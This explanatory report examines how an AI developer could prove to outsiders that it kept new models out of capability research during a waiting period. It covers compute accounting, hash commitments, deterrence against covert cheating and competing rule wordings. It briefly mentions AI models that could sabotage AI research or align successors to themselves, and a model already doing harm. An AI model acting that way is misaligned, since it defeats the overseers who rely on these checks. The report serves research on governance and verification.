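# Proving that an AI model was not used for prohibited internal work

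## What the developer claims and what a proof would have to cover

AI developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and stress how little outsiders know about it. Some of the internal work is capability research, in which people or AI agents try to make AI models more capable. When a model does much of the research behind its successor, each advance can speed up the next. By late 2026, people at the leading companies were proposing to slow this feedback loop by keeping new models out of capability research for a while. Whether a company could prove to outsiders that it had obeyed such a rule is an open problem. A small research field called AI verification is working on it with tools from cryptography, chip design and arms control.

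### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made such a promise. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that outlines legislation and describes steps the company is taking on its own. One step is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before applying that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work from the start, and Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The 14 days may grow (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January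 as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

The sentence that contains the pledge does not provide for an outside check. The closest thing to one came earlier, in September, when Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with employee-like access whose job includes verifying that the company keeps its commitments. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). So some outsiders have a mandate to look into the waiting period, but the pledge does not specify which records they would have to see before they could vouch for it.

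Häggström thinks the offer of a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their explanation is that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A verifier who finds AI agents rewriting training code on the sixth day has therefore not yet found a violation. The developer may run the same task on the same chips with the older model but not with the new one, so the verifier needs to know which model did the work.

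*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published four months before the pledge, describes a world that "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately. Its 1,171 signatories included employees of the companies concerned, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not list them. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, took the request to imply that no company or country will slow down alone, so each needs a way to verify that the others are keeping to an agreement (*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

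Two firms that build such tools, Amodo and Lucid Computing, answered the letter in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. One of their examples of what a developer might one day prove is close to Anthropic's case. It is the claim that the model running on a given set of chips, for example for internal AI research, is a specific model that has passed certain tests. The firms also asked companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one kind of claim. Both firms work at the scale of racks. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and Lucid runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

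### Some vocabulary

A model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, including when it works for long stretches as an agent that writes code, launches experiments and reads the results. Capability research mixes the two, since an agent may design an experiment that trains another, smaller model. Anthropic's pledge mostly concerns inference, because it limits what the new model may work on.

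During training, a developer periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A rule that starts a waiting period "after training" has to specify which checkpoint counts as the finished model.

A natural unit for measuring computing is the chip-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. For example, a developer with 10,000 chips would have 3.36 million chip-hours available over 14 days, and everything the company did with AI in that time would have to fit within that total.

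The remaining two terms, hash and commitment, come from cryptography. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. Suppose the developer computes the hash of today's activity log and gives only the hash to the verifier, the outside party that it must convince. The hash reveals next to nothing about the log. If the verifier asks for the log a month later, the developer hands it over and the verifier computes the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the log in the meantime. A hash used in this way is called a commitment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the idea to a whole data centre. Devices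 on its outside cables would hash all the traffic that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later pick any of the hashes and demand the data behind it.

A commitment fixes a record at a point in time, but it is not evidence that the record was true when the developer made it or that the developer kept no other set of records.

### Why a negative is hard to prove

A single genuine log entry from the fifth day in which the new model tunes its successor's training code would prove that the developer broke its pledge. Even a million genuine, harmless entries would not prove that the developer kept its pledge unless the verifier also knew that there were no others.

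The developer needs a complete record to show that something did not happen, whereas one good record is enough to show that it did. An outsider also needs some reason to believe that the record is complete. For a waiting period, the record must cover at least every copy of the new weights, every chip that could run them, and every hour of the 14 days.

Cryptography alone cannot show that a log is complete, because a hash of an incomplete log is still valid. Compute accounting helps by comparing the declared uses with the chip-hours available, a total that does not come from the log. Suppose the verifier has counted the chips and knows that 3.36 million chip-hours were available, but the declared jobs add up to 3.3 million. The remaining 60,000 chip-hours are unexplained, equivalent to about 180 chips running for the whole fortnight. The verifier can then ask what the developer could do with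 180 chips, which is a much more useful question than whether the developer is honest.

A legal duty to account for everything could replace the need to prove that no prohibited work took place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification procedure may never catch the violation itself, because a guilty party can refuse to cooperate. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may take such a refusal as a sign of a violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. If an AI developer had a duty to account for everything, a gap in its log would be a breach whatever happened during the gap. Honest developers also lose logs, so they would need some margin for this.

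### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND think tank, divide the problem into four subgoals, two on declared uses of computing and two on undeclared ones. They call a use "declared" if the developer has reported it, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. They wrote with treaties between states in mind, but the division also fits a company's pledge.

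| Subgoal | General form | Applied to a 14-day waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is what the developer says it is | Trained models and their outputs came about as the developer claims | A job that the log assigns to the old model really ran on the old model |
| Declared work complies | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires | Jobs that the log assigns to the new model were safety work, security work or something else that the rule permits |
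| Known data centres hide no other work | The declarations account for all use of known AI data centres | No chip in those data centres ran the new model off the books |
| No hidden data centres exist | No one has secret data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations | No copy of the new weights ran on chips unknown to the verifier |

A proof has to cover all four rows, since a developer that satisfies three can still have broken its promise through the fourth. Published proposals usually cover only some of them. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, address the accuracy of declarations and undeclared work in a known data centre, but not hidden data centres. They leave to others the question of whether a declared job was allowed.

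The last question, whether a job was capability research, depends on the job's purpose, while which weights a chip ran, for how long and on what input are facts about machines. Baker and colleagues mostly consider measurable rules, such as a ceiling on the number of operations in a training run or a maximum score on a test for dangerous abilities. A verifier who knows the model, data and code can test for compliance with such rules. No such test exists for whether an experiment was "aimed at improving" capabilities, because the same experiment might serve either a safety team or a capability team.

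Scale is another difference. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly so that inspectors leave small users alone. Anthropic's waiting period lasts two weeks and sets no lower limit on size, so an afternoon's use of the new model for capability research would break it. A method that reliably catches a secret three-month training run may be useless for detecting such brief use. Much of the existing literature therefore doesn't cover the small uses that the pledge also forbids.

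Baker and colleagues consider six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that each could, if fully developed, verify compliance by itself. They also say that much of the technology does not exist yet or has never been tested against a serious attack, and that determined parties could probably get around the technical sources until more research is done. The human sources could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

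### Who has to be convinced

The same evidence can satisfy one verifier and be worthless to another.

A company's own board has the easiest task. It can demand any log in plain text, question any employee, and generally assume that the chips do what their manufacturer claims. It worries that managers have misled it. But the board is responsible for the company's success, so its assurance will do little to convince anyone who doubts the company as a whole.

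An outside auditor sees only what the contract allows and has to trust that there is nothing else to see. Private verifiers that depend on developers' fees also have a reason to grade leniently, according to an argument by Gabriel Weil summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Embedded evaluators have the advantage of working on site, where they hear things that no document contains.

A signed statement is more credible when it is made to a regulator, who can compel answers and punish false ones. Parekh summarises Amodei's proposed legislation as giving government agencies or licensed testers the power to block both releases and internal training. A domestic regulator may still rely on ordinary equipment and on the honesty of most of the people it deals with.

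A rival state has to allow for the possibility that the developer's government is helping to conceal a violation, so Baker and colleagues require methods that work even against states determined to hide one. The rival can't fully trust the hardware either. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip for hidden alterations, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design therefore avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. They also quote US Vice President Vance, who asked in 2025 whether China would pause if America did. Without an answer, a pledge by an American company has little effect on Chinese policy, even if the company keeps it.

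The developer may also distrust the verifier. A developer can let its board read everything, but it cannot let a rival state read anything of value, because the logs contain research plans, customer data and perhaps hints of the weights. In the design of Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives only hashes, and the developer can monitor the outgoing line to check that it carries nothing else. Most of the field's technical difficulty comes from the fact that the developer can show the least to the verifier who most needs evidence.

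### Cheaters who would rather not get caught

Certainty is hard to provide, and many verifiers can accept less. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) works out how much less in a setting unrelated to AI, where parties who distrust each other want to compute something jointly from their private data. Cryptographers in this field had two standard types of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should. A malicious adversary may do anything, and procedures that withstood it were mostly too slow to use at the time. The paper added a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this fairly described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who would be embarrassed and lose their reputation if exposed.

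Security against such an opponent comes with a number ε, the deterrence factor, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy gives the cheater a probability p of cheating successfully, the honest parties must catch the cheater with a probability of at least ε × p. A cheater may still get everything it wanted without being caught, because the definition guarantees only a known minimum risk of exposure.

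This weaker promise is much cheaper to keep. In one of their procedures, one party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one of them, chosen at random, to see whether they are in order. Someone who spoils a single copy escapes only if it happens to be the unopened one, which has a probability of 1/ℓ. A second precaution splits each bit of private input into m random pieces, and together the two give

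ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m)).

ε is one half when ℓ and m are both 3, and about nine tenths when both are 10. Random inspection of a developer's records has the same appeal, because a modest amount of checking creates a substantial risk that a cheating developer will be caught.

How large the risk has to be depends on the stakes. Aumann and Lindell note that a cheater may weigh the chance of exposure against the benefits, and for a developer that calculates in this way the condition for deterrence is simple:

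q × L > G,

where q is the chance of detection, L the loss to the developer if the verifier catches it, and G the gain from the breach. Say a breach is worth $100 million. If q is one half, any loss above $200 million makes the breach a bad bet. If q is 5 percent, the loss has to exceed $2 billion.

This form of the condition assumes that the developer keeps the gain even when the verifier catches it. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger kind of security, in which a cheater who gets caught learns nothing. A waiting period that outsiders check afterwards can't provide this, because whatever the new model discovered during the two prohibited weeks is already in the company's code and its researchers' heads, and a ruling can't remove it. The penalty alone therefore has to outweigh the gain.

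Anthropic's gain from a breach would be real but limited. It could use a better research tool at most two weeks earlier, in a race where Amodei, quoted by Constantin, calls six weeks "very substantial". It would mainly lose reputation, and it has staked a good deal of its reputation on this subject. It also has a less damaging option than cheating, because it can end an experiment openly. The covert model seems to fit such a company well. It fits much less well for a government that believes its survival depends on winning the race. The gain G is then enormous and embarrassment matters little, so only a q close to 1 would deter the government.

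Exposure also has to convince people other than the verifier, or L stays small. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a refinement called covert security with public verifiability, in which whoever catches a cheat can produce a certificate that anyone can check and that reveals none of the honest parties' private data. An AI auditor bound to secrecy would need something similar, because outsiders who can't see the evidence have no way to judge between its accusation and the developer's denial.

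An accusation of cheating also has to be correct. This is manageable in cryptography, where cheating is defined exactly as achieving something that would have been impossible if a trusted outsider had done the computation for everyone. A developer under a waiting period has no such definition. If its staff and the auditor can examine the same job and disagree in good faith about whether it was capability research, a breach is hard to prove and easy to deny, and the threat of exposure loses most of its deterrent effect.

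## Which work is prohibited, and which wordings can be checked

Anthropic pledges to keep a new model out of research "aimed at" more capable successors, so whether a job breaks the pledge depends on the intent behind it. Other published rules for slowing the same feedback loop depend on the effect of the work, the age of the model, or whether the model ran at all. The same job can therefore break one rule and be allowed under another, and the developer would need different records to show that it complied with each.

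### Rules about aims

Two news reports paraphrased the pledge in ways that prohibit more than Anthropic's own wording does. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, shortened the description of the prohibited work to research "aimed at improving future models". Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, reported that Anthropic would wait before using a new model to help build its successors. Under Anthropic's wording, the new model could spend its first day on a method for making the next Claude more honest, because the aim is not a more capable model. Both paraphrases would forbid this, since a more honest successor is an improved one and the method helps to build it.

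*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes yet another wording, from Amodei's proposed law. During the waiting period, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This wording doesn't mention aims, but "used to enhance" can refer either to the purpose of the use or to its result. If a safety experiment unexpectedly produces a better training method, the developer has broken the law only if the phrase refers to the result.

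Evidence about aims consists of research plans, instructions to agents, team assignments, internal messages and the testimony of the people involved. The developer's own staff produce nearly all of it. Staff can also honestly have two aims at once, in which case the verifier must make a judgement even if the record is complete and truthful.

Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum. At one end are uses that Anthropic and other companies have relied on for years, such as having models write data-filtering code or speed up the mathematical operations on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between these extremes, but it separates work by date, not by position on the spectrum. The new model may not write data-filtering code on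 the fifth day to make its successor more capable, even though it may start an entire research programme on the fifteenth. A date is much easier to check than a position on a spectrum. Within the 14 days, however, the verifier still has to decide what counts as capability research.

### Rules about effects

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to limit the share of their computing that goes to capability research and to publish audited figures, so they need a way to classify every job. Their definition covers all computing that has any positive effect on capabilities, whatever its intention and even if the work also benefits safety. The core cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

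Nobody can observe a job's effect on the next model while the job is running. An experiment may matter only a year later, in combination with ten others. To establish the effect, a verifier would have to know what happened to the output and how the next model would have turned out without it. In practice, the people and AI classifiers who sort jobs have to predict the effect from each job's content.

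Dean and Larsen's threshold also varies. Their definition begins with "any" positive effect, but research still counts as non-capability work if its effect is "minimal", and internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effect. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and has many edge cases. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use computing from the non-capability category in ways that raise capabilities a lot.

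That is a fair answer for a limit on shares of computing. In their illustration, capability research takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a limit and 20 percent with one. If the reviewers put 1 percent of 100,000 equal-sized jobs in the wrong category, the published share is off by at most one percentage point. But under an outright ban such as Anthropic's, each of those 1,000 errors is either a missed breach or a false accusation.

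Even for a limit on shares, the size of a job is a poor guide to its importance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. However, Scher also cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations changes with scale, so confirming it takes many more chips. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capability work among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception.

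A proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind much of this work, avoids the need to classify work by its purpose. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies might have to devote a minimum share of their computing, such as 25 percent, to safety work. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from this work, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether it really concerned safety. A company that labelled capability research as safety work would be giving it away to competitors, and outsiders could spot flagrant cases. It is far easier to check whether a company published something than to predict its effects. However, publication doesn't undo a capability gain and may spread it.

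### Rules about the age of the model

Another option in the same proposal would let companies use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". Lifland and colleagues argue that the delay would slow the feedback loop and postpone the moment when AI models can sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves.

The limit could also be a level of capability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes one variant in which a developer may use any model no more capable than those it trained a given number of months ago, and another, a "freeze", in which the permitted level stays fixed. A verifier needs a dated record of training to check a model's age, but a test that both sides accept to check its capability. A small, specialised model that finished training last week would fail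 the age rule but probably pass the capability rule.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes amending Amodei's law so that no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Outsiders could check the release date, but not whether the model on sale is the one used in the laboratory. Patel accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use its restricted model Mythos for internal research only if Fable, the generally available counterpart, was also out. The rule would therefore need a test of when two models are similar enough to count as one.

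These rules are about models, but each still includes a clause about the work. Under the nine-month rule, a developer may use a two-month-old model for contracts, customer support or accounting, but not for AI research. The verifier therefore still has to check what the young model did. A longer period makes this harder, because over nine months a developer will want to use its best models for almost everything except AI research, and someone has to classify all of those jobs.

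### A rule against nearly all use

The strictest of these wordings came out on 11 November 2026, almost three weeks before Anthropic's pledge. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that a developer must file the hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. For a set number of calendar days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. One reason to raise it is that more capable models may have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

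The hash identifies exactly which weights the developer filed, and the auditor knows when the hash arrived. Each checkpoint has its own waiting period, so nobody has to decide when training "finished". If a developer files a checkpoint every day, then after the initial wait it can move to a newer one every day, staying a fixed number of days behind its latest training.

The rule covers a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, from any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute level of capability are exempt. A developer that wrongly treats a family as exempt and later discovers the mistake would face a penalty, but the proposal doesn't specify the penalty or give a figure for "substantially". A hash of the weights can't show whether a family is covered, because it carries no information about how capable the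 model is.

An emergency exemption lets the auditor authorise early use of a model. For example, a developer might need its newest, corrected model to stop another one that is already doing harm. Such permission covers one named checkpoint and only the response to that incident. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes it within a deadline that the proposal leaves blank. This is fairly easy for a verifier to work with, because the written permission names the weights and the incident. But the auditor has to decide quickly, probably with the developer as the main source of information, and the model may have done most of the work it was authorised to do before anyone revokes the permission.

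### Are rules about models easier to check?

Under Anthropic's pledge, the nine-month rule and annawang's rule, the verifier has to find out which weights ran each job. Jobs on older weights need no further checking, but for jobs on new weights the verifier also has to know what they were for. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, capability research by an old model counts too, so it doesn't matter which model ran a job, but someone has to classify every job in the company.

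The wordings therefore differ mainly in how many jobs someone must judge by their content. Under annawang's rule, it is a breach for the new model to draft a contract or repair a database, whatever the purpose. Anthropic's pledge permits drafting the contract, and it also permits repairing the database unless the database serves capability research, so a verifier would have to find out what the database is used for.

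Facts about models are also easier to agree on, because a hash settles whether two files of weights are the same. Getting hold of the facts is another matter. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, lists what a verifier would need in order to check a delay on internal use:

- No internal job runs a restricted model.
- The verifier can tell internal jobs from work for customers.
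- The company does not bring in AI research done by models that it has released to the public, or by other companies' models.
- The records account for all of the company's computing.

The third item again requires checking the content of the work. A company might keep its new model from its own researchers but sell access to customers, and someone would then have to check that none of those customers was doing the company's research for it.

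Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions includes restricting chips to approved models and monitoring what models produce for signs of prohibited research. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Among the five for declared chips, content monitoring ranks second and restriction to approved models ranks last. That low ranking may not apply to a waiting period, because Scher has in mind an international halt to AI development, under which an approved model could still do prohibited research. A waiting period doesn't restrict research by older models, so a verifier who knows which model ran can establish much more about compliance.

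Rules about models are easier to judge but no easier to document, and they also forbid more. Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day. Gangwar says the company has recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and under annawang's rule a new model could not help with such work until its waiting period ended.

### Disputed cases

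The table applies each wording to work that a new model might do during its wait.

| Work by the new model | Anthropic's purpose test | Dean and Larsen's effect test | Nine-month rule | annawang's non-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that also raises capabilities | Allowed if safety is the aim | Counts as capability work | Depends on what "AI research" includes | Forbidden |
| Evaluations of the model | Allowed if safety is the aim | Depends on the effect | Depends on what "AI research" includes | Allowed as safety testing |
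| Coding help | Depends on the project | Counts if it supports capability work | Forbidden for AI research | Forbidden |
| Generating data to train a more capable model | Forbidden | Counts as capability work | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Continued training of the same checkpoint | Not addressed | Counts if the model becomes more capable | Not addressed | Allowed |

A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and more useful. The effect test discourages safety teams from developing such methods, because the work counts against the company's allowance for capability research. Under the purpose test, a capability team benefits from describing the same work as safety research.

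Every developer needs evaluations, but exempting them could allow some prohibited AI research. A test of whether a model can speed up AI research has to give the model some of that research to do, and the model's answers may be good enough to use. Test scores also help researchers decide which training methods to keep. Dean and Larsen class both evaluations and coding agents as internal inference, and would divide that whole category by effect on capabilities. Even annawang's rule, which otherwise avoids questions of purpose, needs agreement on what counts as "safety testing".

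Coding help is hard to classify because teams share tools. If the new model fixes a fault in the software that schedules jobs on the chips, every later experiment runs a little faster, whichever team runs it. This may be the kind of work that Amodei calls "mundane and unremarkable". Someone applying the purpose test could reasonably classify the repair as maintenance, but Dean and Larsen's definition covers any work that has a positive effect on capabilities.

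A company can generate training data as a by-product of serving customers. If it later trains on the results, Dean and Larsen count that part of the service as capability work. In their illustration, that part takes up 2 percent of all computing. Anthropic's pledge doesn't settle this case, because the model was being used to answer a customer at the time. The rule from annawang doesn't settle it either, because it limits only internal use.

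Continued training causes a subtler problem. In reinforcement learning, a model runs at large scale to attempt many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights based on the scores. annawang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use, so the exemption presumably covers these attempts. If the developer used the same attempts to train a different model, producing them would count as prohibited data generation. The chips do the same thing in both cases, so the verifier has to find out which model was trained on the output.

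annawang decided against having the proposal block further training as well, for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to test fewer checkpoints, and improved algorithms would accumulate during the delay and could all take effect at once when training resumed.

Another open question is which related versions of a model share its waiting period. annawang notes that the clock could start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is sufficiently similar to the version the company ends up using. If it starts with the first, the waiting period could end before training does, and if it starts with the final one, every small adjustment could restart it. Filing each checkpoint separately avoids both problems but requires many filings.

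Small improvements raise the same issue. Amodei's draft covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", but the quoted passage does not specify which model they are compared with. If each version is compared only with the one before, a company could make a series of small improvements and never wait. annawang prevents this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the gains of exempt versions add up. The choice of baseline also matters for forecasts. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the "generous" assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

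### Monitored research and banned research

Most of these wordings have only two categories, permitted and prohibited, so every disputed case must go into one of them. A draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 adds a middle category by dividing restricted research into controlled research, which may go ahead under monitoring, and banned research, which may not go ahead at all. Scher's 2026 paper uses "restricted" only for the banned kind and leaves open which research belongs there. It classes OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations, meaning ones likely to do prohibited research because they have the expertise and resources or because their legitimate work resembles it.

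One of Scher's mechanisms for such organisations is to register plans for controlled research in advance so that inspectors can review them. In a waiting period, this could cover safety research that raises capabilities as a side effect. The developer would file a plan before the new model started work, and any project without a plan would be a breach, whatever its aim. Inspectors would still have to decide which plans were acceptable, but they could do so before the model produced anything. The developer would have to let inspectors read its research plans, and it may agree to this for an auditor under contract but not for a rival state.

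## Accounting for all of the developer's computing

Under any of these rules, the verifier can check the developer's records against the chip-hours available. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the aspects of AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon. It also notes that only a few companies have computing power on this scale.

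Lifland gives the auditor two tasks, one for declared uses of computing and one for undeclared uses. Bookkeeping helps with both, but it covers only listed chips.

### Balancing the account

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting as a way to rule out a secret large training run. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms that the registry is correct. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

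The account starts with a registry, in which Scher and Thiergart would have operators list every AI chip and its location. Inspectors would check the identifiers of a random sample and install cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think the registry and the counts could be set up in less than a year, since neither needs new technology, but inspectors would need access to the buildings. Future chips might make some visits unnecessary. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that could confirm a chip's approximate location. It could also combine figures from many chips into a single total, which a rival could check without seeing the details.

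Most large fleets mix several types of chip, so the next step is to convert them to one unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counts 16 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 5 H100s, based on operations per second. An hour on an A100 therefore counts as about 0.31 of an hour on an H100. A different ratio would change every percentage a company reports, and Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use. Conversion matters less for a waiting period, because the hours on each type of chip must be fully accounted for anyway.

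The developer then logs every job, adds up the hours and compares the sum with the capacity of the fleet:

capacity = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder.

A developer with 200,000 chips of one type has 67.2 million chip-hours available over 14 days. If the log contains 61.8 million chip-hours of work and the developer reports 4.7 million of idle time, 0.7 million remain unexplained. That is equivalent to about 2,100 chips running for the full 14 days.

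Idle time is the easiest entry to get wrong. Dean and Larsen count as idle time spare machines kept in case others fail, downtime, and new racks that haven't started work. In their example, idle time is 7 percent of all computing, which would be 14,000 chips in a fleet of 200,000. An idle chip has no job for an auditor to inspect, so the developer needs other evidence that it was idle, such as repair records or power readings.

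A developer's computing is easiest to account for when every chip is off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on methods like inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. A waiting period can't depend on a shutdown, because the developer may continue its research with older models.

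Even when chips are busy, a job may need far fewer chip-hours than the log shows for it, either because the code is inefficient or because the developer has overstated the need. The logged hours would still add up. Baker and colleagues therefore list another research problem, estimating how efficiently a declared job should have run on a given cluster.

Even a correct account leaves some computing unexplained, and how much that matters depends on the smallest violation the verifier is looking for. An unexplained 0.7 million chip-hours is too little to hide a prohibited training run that would take 10 million. But running a finished model takes much less computing than training it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. If one copy of the new model needs eight chips, the 2,100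 unexplained chips could run about 260 copies at once.

For the same reason, a verifier can't save much effort by ignoring small facilities. Scher and Thiergart would exclude chips that are too few or too weak for a large training run, although they warn that developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Under a waiting period, the verifier has to account for every site with enough chips to run one copy of the model.

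### A log of every job

The AI Futures Project has published a scheme for applying this kind of accounting to a whole company. Lifland proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures" on 10 November 2026, and Dean and Larsen set out the details a week later. Under the scheme, companies would publish audited figures drawn from a log of all their computing.

Each log entry records the chip type, the time window and the number of chip-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work. The table gives volumes of text in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

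| Kind of work | User | Model | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | No field | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Access key or login | Yes | Tokens; transcript; whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Yes | Tokens; transcript; whether the work feeds into training; links to AI research jobs it launched |
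| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Yes | Tokens; transcript; link to the work it monitors |

The log omits transcripts where the company has agreed to zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep the user's prompts or the model's answers.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then use Dean and Larsen's effect test to decide which entries count as capability research. In the example disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent of the company's computing and serving customers takes 19 percent. Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse, and research with minimal effect on capabilities take 4 percent each. Idle time and customer work that feeds back into training make up the rest.

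Dean and Larsen imagine a new disclosure every two weeks, so one report could cover a 14-day waiting period. It would explain how the company and the auditor arrived at the figures, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, which the company would draw at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Readers could then judge whether the projects that the company classified as outside the cap seem to belong there.

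The example chart has no slice for unexplained computing. An auditor who could not account for 1 percent of the chip-hours would have to report them among the unresolved discrepancies, so a reader who saw only the chart would miss them. Lifland considers public disclosure less essential than the auditor's verification. That seems right for a waiting period, since the verifier needs individual entries more than percentages.

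Such an account requires the developer to give up some secrecy. An auditor who follows a research job through the log can find the code, the datasets and the name of the person in charge. Scher and Thiergart call the need for access to code a major downside of registries, even when the checks are meant to keep the code confidential, because code is among the most sensitive information a developer has.

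The scheme is also new and untested. Dean and Larsen chose to publish quickly and say that they are "not very confident in any given detail". They still expect that, even before the auditing is perfect, a chief executive and board will want to make sure the company's own records are right if false figures carry real legal liability.

### Finding the new model in the log

To check whether a developer kept to a waiting period, the auditor has to look at the entries behind the published shares, because the shares don't distinguish between models. If 64 percent of the computing went to capability research, either the old model or the new one might have done all of the agents' work.

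In Dean and Larsen's sample database, customers use models called m5 and m5-mini, while someone inside the company runs "m6-preview" on H100 chips and processes 6.2 million tokens. If m6-preview were in its waiting period, the auditor would need to find out what those tokens were for.

Entries for research jobs have no field for a model, although the pledge depends on which model did the research. Links between entries partly make up for this. A research job's entry links to the agent that started it, and an internal inference entry names the model and links to the research jobs that the model launched. An auditor could therefore trace an experiment back to m5 or m6-preview, or list the experiments that m6-preview launched.

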